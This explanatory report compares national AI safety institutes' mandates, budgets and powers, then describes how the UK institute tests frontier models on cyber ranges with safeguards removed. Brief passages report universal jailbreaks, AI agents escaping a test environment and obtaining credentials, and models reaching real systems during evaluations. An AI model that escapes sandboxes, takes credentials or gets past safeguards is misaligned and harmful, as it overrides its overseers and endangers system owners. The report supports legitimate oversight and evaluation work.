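# National AI safety institutes: mandates, international principles and calls for ethical frameworks

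## What a national AI safety institute is

A national AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI and develops methods for doing so. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan opened a third in February 2024. Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France, India, Australia and the European Union have since created or designated bodies that do some or all of the same work under various names. They focus mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most cannot compel a company to hand over a model or withhold one from release.

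### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023 ministers had to make policy on a technology that very few people in government could examine for themselves. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British institute, reported that only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most testing took place inside the companies that built them. Outsiders, including governments, could not verify the results, and developers shared no common standard of quality. Private testers could not answer some questions at all, such as whether a model gives real help with a weapon, because the answer depends on information that states keep secret. Two months earlier the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the team that grew into the institute, had called for a neutral third party to develop the tests, since AI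 companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

The British government hired researchers for its Frontier AI Taskforce and then for its AI Safety Institute. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, wrote in his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, in October 2023 that the research team had tripled and its members had a combined 150 years of frontier research experience. By May 2024 the institute had hired more than 30 technical researchers. Now called the AI Security Institute, it reports that it has evaluated over 30 advanced models since November 2023. It shared the results mainly with government and the companies, so the public has seen only part of them.

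An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Designing one starts with defining the measurement construct, the exact capability or property that the test should measure. A set of chemistry exam questions, for instance, measures knowledge of chemistry rather than the practical help a novice would get in a laboratory. The testers then adjust prompts, tools and settings until the test shows what the model can do, a step called capability elicitation. If they do this badly, they will underrate the model, an error that the British founding paper listed among the problems the institute might research.

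Pre-deployment access lets an institute test a company's model before public release, when the company can still act on a bad result. This access has mostly been voluntary. In 2024 some journalists reported that companies had failed to give it to the British institute, which the institute denied. The American institute has since signed a series of agreements with developers. NIST (2026), the federal measurement agency that houses it, reported in May that developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what the models can do when they don't refuse requests.

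The British government hoped its institute would help governments and companies make better-informed decisions and give early warning of the worst risks. The institute would not declare any AI system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions.

### From one taskforce to a dozen bodies

The British institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, when its leaders described it as "a start-up inside government". It became the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced an institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. Japan put its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry. *Understanding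 the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as a "first wave", all strongly influenced by the British preparations for Bletchley.

Other countries soon set up their own institutes. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Singapore designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its institute. Canada and South Korea founded institutes in November 2024, and France created a national institute for AI evaluation and security at the end of January 2025. In the same week, India announced a hub-and-spoke institute, in which a small central office assigns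 work to partner institutions. Australia announced its institute in November 2025. Kenya joined the Network without first setting out what its institute would look like.

### What the new names meant

In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the new name to dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), said that the team had always had these priorities and that work on bias and discrimination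 belonged in other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

That account fits the institute's practice better than it fits the founding paper. In November 2023 the government named societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as one of four priorities for early evaluations. The evaluations that the institute described in May 2024 covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents, and attempts to get past a model's safeguards, but not discrimination. When it was renamed, the institute therefore seems to have dropped a task that it had hardly begun, at least in public. It kept some work on societal questions, since its later *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes results on "broader societal impacts" as well as on weapons-related science and cybersecurity.

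The US change went further in tone. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or US CAISI (the Canadian AI Safety Institute has the same initials). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. US CAISI would stay in NIST, and would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But the institute's three goals of 2024 had all been about AI safety, and the new list of tasks does not include the phrase. The list instead includes comparing American with "adversary" systems, searching for backdoors in foreign models,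 and defending American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

In October 2026, US CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had by then begun to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the White House had unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord on 29 September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI", so this time little changed except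 the vocabulary. Much of the centre's published work still carries the older name.

An institute's place in government may matter more than its name. In July 2026 the British prime minister broke up the science and technology department and, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. (The same reorganisation created an "AI Taskforce", unrelated to the one of 2023.) The institute still describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In October 2026 its scientists were testing the newest models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

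The American centre has moved in the same direction, with much less of the change set out in writing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. It also said that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. NIST lists a draft guidance document from the centre that is open for comment into 2027, so the centre either did not stop publishing entirely or has since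 resumed.

### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

Each feature had a practical use. Technical standing helped with recruitment: the American institute attracted Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the British one attracted Geoffrey Irving, known for work on debate between AI systems as a safety method. A place in government gave the institutes legitimacy, possible access to sensitive information from other agencies, and some bargaining power, because a company that refused a voluntary test might face stronger measures. The narrow mandate kept them from becoming responsible for everything to do with AI, and the lack of regulatory power spared them the procedures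 and political fights that come with it. The study leaves open a tension in this arrangement, since institutes without regulatory power get their access partly because companies expect that another part of government might use such power.

The same study sorts the institutes' work into three functions: research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations at the core of each. The institutes research new tests and the science behind them, including the British institute's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their standards work turns what they learn into guidance for others. For example, the American institute drafted guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models, and the Japanese one mapped its country's AI guidelines for business onto an American risk framework. The institutes also bring governments, companies and researchers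 together, for example through the summits or agreements to share testing methods.

Even in the first wave, some institutes did not fully match this description. Japan's institute announced that it would not do its own research and development and planned to use other institutes' evaluations. The clearest exception is the European Union's AI Office. It has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU in the Network, but it is also a regulator because it enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Singapore's body grew out of a university research centre, and South Korea's is part of a public research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The French government included innovation alongside safety from the beginning.

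Araujo and colleagues guessed in 2024 that a second wave of institutes might follow, with more interest in innovation and the benefits of AI, and that it would appeal to developing countries. They cited the debate in India, which focused on health, education and agriculture. India's institute partly fits their prediction, with its emphasis on Indian data and the country's social and linguistic diversity. They did not foresee that a founding member, the United States, would also move towards innovation within a year. They also recorded a complaint, which still applies, that the first institutes were so specialised that they might neglect fairness and bias. After the renamings in London and Washington, a government that wants those subjects covered has to assign them to another body or ask outsiders for help.

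### Principles, frameworks, standards and laws

People use terms such as "principle" loosely, but the differences between them determine what an institute can do with a text. A principle states in general terms what AI should respect, but gives no test for it. For example, the Bletchley Declaration, which the governments at the 2023 summit signed, calls for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", but nobody could fail a model on that sentence alone.

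An ethical framework is a structured set of principles, questions and procedures for judging whether an AI system is acceptable. A hospital might use one to ask whose records trained a diagnostic tool, whether it errs more often for some patients than for others, and who can overrule it. Answering these questions takes judgement, so two careful reviewers may disagree.

A standard is a specification that a recognised standards body has agreed and that an assessor can use to check conformity. The best-known such body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In Europe, the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC write "harmonised standards", which give companies a technical way to meet a legal duty. NIST's guidelines, often mentioned alongside these standards, are voluntary guidance. Most of what the institutes write is also voluntary guidance, which a standards body may later take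 up.

A law binds companies whether or not they agree with the principle behind it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents. Codes of practice fall between the law and the voluntary texts. Following the EU's code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but a company that declines must still prove compliance by other means.

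### Grants, tenders, consortia and consultations

No institute does all its work in-house, and the ways institutes bring in outsiders differ in who defines the task and who pays. A call for proposals is a public invitation to submit projects for funding, judged against stated criteria. When a call offers grants, the funder names a problem and applicants propose how to address it, as with the British institute's Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants. India's government uses the term "expression of interest" (EoI) for its calls, and applicants submit a project outline and their credentials.

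In a tender, the buyer specifies the product or service it wants, bidders compete on quality and price, and the winner delivers under contract. An institute that needs 500 test questions in Swahili by a fixed date would issue a tender, but one that still needs to learn how to test models in Swahili would do better with a grant call.

Organisations in a consortium work together on shared problems, often without pay. NIST runs an AI consortium with six task groups on different aspects of measurement and evaluation. In a public consultation, an agency publishes a draft, anyone may comment, and the agency decides what to change. The American centre is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft about evaluating "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system.

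## Mandates, powers and budgets compared

Governments have given their AI safety institutes similar work but very different means of doing it. The institutes differ in their founding instruments, parent bodies, required tasks, budgets and staff, and power over companies.

A minister can rename or close an institute that a minister created by announcement, but changing one created by statute requires parliament to amend the law. An institute's parent body affects who sees its results first and whose priorities prevail. Budgets matter because the people an institute needs could earn much more at the companies whose models they would test. Being established in law does not necessarily give an institute power over companies. South Korea's institute, for example, is written into law but has no power to compel a company.

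The figures in the table come from different years and cover different periods, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| | Founding instrument | Parent body | Main tasks | Money and staff | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Prime minister's announcement, 2023 | Cabinet Office | Testing models, research on mitigations, proposals for standards | £240m (2025) plus £120m (2026); over 100 technical staff | None; tests by agreement |
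| United States | Executive action, 2023; new task list, 2025 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Security tests, voluntary agreements, comparisons with foreign models | Up to $10m from Congress for fiscal 2024 | None |
| European Union | Commission decision and AI Act, 2024 | European Commission | Enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, evaluating them | More than 125 staff (2025) | Can demand access, order changes and impose fines |
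| Japan | Government decision, 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Coordinating ministries, guides to evaluation | – | None |
| South Korea | Government launch, 2024; AI Basic Act, in force 2026 | Electronics and telecommunications research institute | Risk analysis, evaluation methods, research on standards | – | None; the science minister enforces the Act |
| Singapore | Government designation, 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Research and testing methods | S$50m for the host centre (2022) | None |
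| Canada | Federal budget, 2024 | Department for innovation and industry | Research on the risks of advanced AI | C$50m over five years | None |
| France | Government decision, 2025 | Defence secretariat and enterprise directorate | Coordinating four public bodies | No separate legal entity | None |
| Australia | Minister's announcement, 2025 | Department for industry and science | Monitoring, testing, sharing information | A$29.9m | None |
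| Kenya | Membership of the Network | – | – | – | – |
| India | Minister's announcement, 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, in the electronics ministry | Indian tools, frameworks, training, preparedness | ₹20.46 crore for the whole safety pillar | None |

### Britain tests by agreement

The UK government created its institute without an Act of Parliament. The prime minister announced it on 26 October 2023. A week later, the technology secretary told a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was moving into "a more permanent structure" (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The government's founding paper gave the new body a mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

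Ministers have since added to the institute's tasks without changing its legal position. It now develops and tests mitigations as well as measuring risks. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation.

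Official statements about the UK institute's parent body are inconsistent. The government's fact sheet on the July 2026 reorganisation placed the institute in the Cabinet Office. According to Computer Weekly, however, a minister told the House of Lords that it would belong to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new office that combines 10 Downing Street with the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The institute's own website still named the abolished science department at the end of November. The best guide is the institute's official government page, which lists it as "part of the Cabinet Office". The Lords statement is consistent with this if the minister meant the part of the Cabinet Office that the new office absorbed.

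The institute's budget has grown along with its tasks. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in 2025 that the institute would receive £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million. The prime minister's office later mentioned a further £500 million from the Budget, but that sum also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. According to the 2025–26 annual report of the science department, DSIT, the institute had over 100 technical staff, about three times as many as in May 2024.

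In de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the two directors who run the institute brief Burnham on the growing risks. The institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The taskforce's job is to drive the government's AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities" for growth. Leung's second post gives the institute's findings a short route to policymakers, but it also puts a senior figure from the testing body inside a team with an interest in good news about AI.

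Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that it had asked for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for a reply, and then received a date when its members would be away. A statute could have required the institute, for example, to send Parliament an annual report or give regular evidence to a committee. Without one, the committee had to rely on requests, much as the institute does with companies.

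### The EU AI Office can demand access

A company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union must answer the AI Office's questions. The European Commission set up the office within its digital department in January 2024. The AI Act then gave the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for these models, which the office exercises on its behalf.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require a company to hand over documents about a model. If these are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it request changes, restrict the model's availability, or have it withdrawn from the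 market. A company that refuses access or ignores such a request can be fined under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could use these enforcement powers, so there is little experience of them yet. The Act does not require a company to get the office's approval, or to wait for an evaluation to finish, before releasing a model. If a company cooperates, British testers may therefore see its model before European officials do, even though those officials have legal powers.

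The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some worked on safety. Others promoted European AI, supported its use in industry, or wrote guidance for companies. A regulator with this many jobs has to divide its technical experts between researching new tests and checking whether particular companies have obeyed the law.

### Japan coordinates

Japan's institute works mainly through other bodies. It has a small secretariat, and a council of ministries and public research organisations agrees on its direction. In September 2024 it published a guide to what an AI safety evaluation should cover and another on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Companies are not required to follow either guide.

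The AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines, and it leaves investigation and guidance to the Japanese government rather than Japan's AI Safety Institute.

This arrangement is cheap and helps to keep a dozen ministries and agencies from writing conflicting guidance. Its weakness is that it depends on research done elsewhere. Institutes publish many of their tools, so a coordinator can use their methods, but findings are harder to obtain because the British institute publishes only some of its own. Japanese ministers who want to know how a particular new model behaves in Japanese, or in a Japanese hospital, will need someone in Japan to test it.

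### South Korea wrote its institute into law

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Article 12 allows the science minister to operate an AI safety research institute and lists its tasks: analysing risks, studying safety policy, developing evaluation criteria and methods, researching safety technology and standards, and cooperating with other countries. The article also lets the government fund the institute.

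Article 32 of the Act requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to report the results to the ministry. The institute may help with this work, but only the minister can investigate a suspected breach or order a company to correct it. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is ₩30 million, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

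The institute thus has a legal basis, which its British and Japanese counterparts lack, but this gives it limited protection. Under the Act, the minister "may" operate an institute but doesn't have to, so a future minister could weaken it by cutting its budget, without changing the law. Article 32 is probably more valuable to the institute, because it requires developers to give the ministry safety information whether or not they want to work with the institute's researchers.

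### Smaller budgets and existing hosts

Most other governments attached their institutes to existing organisations. In 2024, Singapore made a university centre its national institute, having put S$50 million into the centre in 2022. Canada placed its institute in the department for innovation and industry, with C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council carries out projects for the government, while CIFAR, a research organisation, funds academics to study questions of their own. A Canadian bill to regulate high-impact AI systems lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

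France did not create a legal entity. Instead, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the Directorate General for Enterprises jointly steer four public bodies: the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory, and a government team that examines digital platforms. Together, these bodies work on national security risks, support for AI regulation, and the reliability of models. Kenya's institute is the least defined, as the country joined the Network before describing it.

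In November 2025, Australia's industry minister promised A$29.9 million for an institute opening in early 2026. Its first job advertisements covered weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, loss of control over AI, and influence operations, which the personal blog hey.paris called a broad remit for the money. The blog also asked what the institute would test, since Australia imports its most capable models and may see them only after they have gone on sale elsewhere. It suggested the institute find a niche, such as how models handle Indigenous names and regional accents.

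Australia's institute deals with AI models, but the government gave the job of drafting binding rules to a separate office, which it opened in the prime minister's department in July 2026 to "design and legislate" a national AI standard. The mandatory requirements announced in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* are for large data centres, including their use of energy and water.

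Australia's choice matters because the American institute was created by the executive, which let a new commerce secretary rewrite its task list in a single statement. The same blog concluded that the institute "collapsed because it existed at executive discretion", and that Australia should give its own institute a basis in legislation. "Collapsed" is too strong, since the American centre still signs agreements with developers and tests their models. The advice is sound, because a secretary could not have rewritten tasks fixed in a statute. But the British institute has no statute either, and it has kept growing under three prime ministers from two parties because it has so far had political support.

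### Has India's institute opened?

India's government has given conflicting accounts of whether its AI safety institute has been set up. In May 2025 IndiaAI, which runs the government's AI mission, invited organisations to partner with an institute that "has been established". On 29 July 2026 the junior electronics minister, Jitin Prasada, gave parliament a written reply. According to the news agency ANI's report on the reply, *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), the institute "is being established" as a hub for Indian research on AI safety.

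The partner call sets out a mandate with four parts. The institute is to:

- carry out research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks;
- write frameworks, guidelines, protocols and other support for AI governance that suit India;
- lead training and awareness programmes;
- prepare the country for the next generation of AI systems.

None of the four requires the institute to test a particular model or to obtain one before release. Yet IndiaAI also made the institute responsible for ensuring that AI in India is safe, secure and inclusive, and for protecting citizens from "any harm from the use of AI". No institute could do this by writing benchmarks, and the call gives it no power over the companies and ministries that use AI.

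The institute's structure may explain part of the confusion over its status. Under the hub-and-spoke plan, partners set up "cells" that carry out the technical work. The government could therefore have launched the institute on paper, begun to recruit partners, and still had no working centre a year later. Both statements would then be true in a sense, though Indian officials have not offered this explanation.

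The usual signs of a working institute are hard to find. Neither the partner call nor ANI's account of Prasada's reply names a director, a headcount, a budget or a model that the institute has tested. In 2025, applicants had to send questions about the call to a fellow's mailbox at the electronics ministry. Of the IndiaAI Mission's budget of about ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million), ₹20.46 crore, or 0.2 per cent, is for the whole "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar, which includes the institute. Prasada did give parliament exact numbers for other parts of the mission, including 58 centres of excellence, 543 data and AI laboratories and 686 fellowships.

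In the autumn of 2026, the Indian press disagreed about whether India had an AI safety institute. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) described the institute as already established. A week later, Hindustan Times' opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) treated it as something India did not yet have. It warned that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the developing world and "India will inherit their answers".

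*Business Standard* interviewed two people from the industry who wanted different laws but both put independent testing ahead of further principles. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, called for "an independent regulator with actual teeth" that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay an unsafe release. He said tests for India would have to cover language, accent, gender, caste, religion and income, even for foreign models. Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, thought a general AI law would burden start-ups in a country that mostly uses other people's models. He wanted binding rules where companies deploy AI in hiring, credit, insurance and public services, and voluntary rules for the underlying models.

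The Indian government sees no reason to slow down and argues that the country should concentrate on applications and on models that suit its people. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 rely largely on existing laws and sector regulators. But on 8 October 2026 the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that a draft consultation paper on AI regulation would appear within 30 days. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, reported that it would cover safety and security, a "human-first" approach, retraining, inclusion and limits on harm. Vaishnaw said that a law alone could not regulate AI and promised a "techno-legal approach", with a large role for industry in carrying out the rules.

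An approach that relies on technical solutions needs somebody to check whether they work. If industry supplies both the systems and the safeguards, the safety institute is the obvious choice to test them, so its slow start is a problem for the government's policy.

### Would legal powers help?

The dispute over powers became concrete in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute, the best equipped of the national institutes. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the decision on 9 September. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association story.

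The White House then intervened, wanting American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This was the second refusal in a month for Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its early access to both companies' models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

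During those weeks the institute had no legal power to insist. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, called the institute's earlier access "a system of patronage" that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, as officials now suspected, of the American government.

Criticism of the voluntary system began earlier. The campaign group ControlAI wants the British government to turn the institute into an independent regulator that can set and enforce safety standards for frontier models, and argues that ministers have already promised to put it on a statutory footing. A UK Parliament committee asked in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after AI agents escaped from a test environment and obtained credentials linked to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said in the Commons that the institute's work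 before release had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that a number of these cases were already illegal.

Dodds's example supports a wider mandate as much as a stronger one. The institute's published evaluations deal mainly with security risks. A right to block Grok's release would have helped only if somebody had tested for sexualised images and found the problem in time.

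Ministers defend the present system on two grounds. When an MP asked Kyle in July 2025 whether he planned to give the institute statutory powers, his junior minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan (2026) gave the second ground in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, arguing that working closely with companies "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks". He said that the institute's tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities in the companies' models.

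Joint exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safeguards on almost any request. A company has good reason to show such weaknesses to researchers who will help repair them, but less reason to volunteer them to an official who could fine it. Its lawyers would probably also want to review any messages to that official before they were sent.

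But the September refusals count against the claim that independence from enforcement wins cooperation. The British institute had no enforcement powers, and it lost access anyway. Araujo and colleagues noted that cooperation also seems to depend on the threat of stronger measures from another part of government. In Britain, that threat is weak for frontier models. Narayan said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and he claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quoted a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued, which is different from a ban. A rule about training in Britain also does not apply to models that American companies train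 in the United States and sell to British users.

It is less certain that legal powers would have worked better in September. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company would then have to weigh the British market against a request from its country's president. A threat to block sales would be more credible from the EU, whose market is far larger, and less credible from Kenya. British ministers have another reason to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are to supply up to £200 million in AI credits to the government's new biosecurity laboratory. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

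Of the powers on Padmanabhuni's list, the rights to demand a test and investigate an incident would help an institute gather information. The right to order a fix or delay a release would make it an enforcer, and companies might then be afraid to talk to it. A government could let its institute test and investigate, and leave orders and fines to a regulator. South Korea partly does this. Its institute does research and its ministry handles enforcement, but the institute has no right to demand a model. For Britain, this division looks better than either the present system or ControlAI's plan, because it would secure access without asking researchers to punish the companies they work with.

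Burnham has not taken that step. On 30 November he called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, but at home he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. The bill he promised to pass covers the cyber security of essential services, data centres and IT providers.

For most countries, a shortage of testers is the more immediate limit. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, used public information to assess how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation and on verifying that companies comply. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. An institute without people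 who can test models would gain little from a right to demand them.

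## How an institute tests a model

An evaluation begins when testers get access to a model and ends with findings that, in most countries, the company is free to ignore. Testing can last only a few days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is AISI's name for the simulated company network that the models had to attack.

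### Access to the model

An access agreement must specify which version of a model the testers get, for how long, and how many of its safeguards the company will switch off. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make a model refuse or limit help with hacking.

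SecureBio, a non-government organisation that tests models for biological risks, received several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one version lacked the outer filters for dangerous biology, and another lacked both those filters and the refusals that OpenAI trains into the model. Others had the full protection that the public would get. Comparing the versions lets testers separate what the model can do from what an ordinary user could get out of it, and find out which layer of protection is blocking requests.

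When a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, an institute can download and test the model without the company's agreement. The AI Security Institute chose two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released. But testers who wait for the weights can start only after release, and nobody can recall a model that people have already copied.

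### Deciding what to measure

AISI has two kinds of cyber test. The first is a set of narrow tasks, each of which checks a specific skill at one of four levels of difficulty. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025, but in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time. A real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines and recover when a step fails, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself.

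An early range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. But the builders had defended this network weakly and planted a route through it, so it remained unclear how a model would do against a network whose designers had tried to leave no route.

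*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) measures whether a model can, on its own, find and exploit a way through a company network that has no planted route and has had an expert security review. For this test, AISI built Zero Energy, the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, reviewed the design.

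AISI kept internet access off throughout, with good reason. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer.

A cyber range measures what a model does alone, not how much it helps a human attacker. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the American centre's draft guidance, covers this help, known as uplift. An uplift study usually needs human volunteers, some with the model and some without, so it is slower and harder to fit in before a release. Fairness tests need a different design from either.

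### The runs

AISI gave three OpenAI models the task, with no human help during the runs.

| Model | Completed runs | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0 | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The time of 5 hours 18 minutes and cost of $50 highlighted in press coverage come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Its median run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

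Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about the model's success rate on this one network. If the runs were independent and the true rate were *p*, the chance of twelve successes would be *p*¹². That chance falls below 5 per cent when *p* is under about 0.78, so a true rate much lower than 78 per cent would be unlikely to produce this result. The calculation does not apply to other networks, because all twelve runs took place on the same one.

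Because both Astra models solved the range every time, AISI can rank them on it only by time and cost, and cannot tell how much harder a network either could have handled. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, are inconclusive. AISI accepted that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger allowance of text to process, or different prompts.

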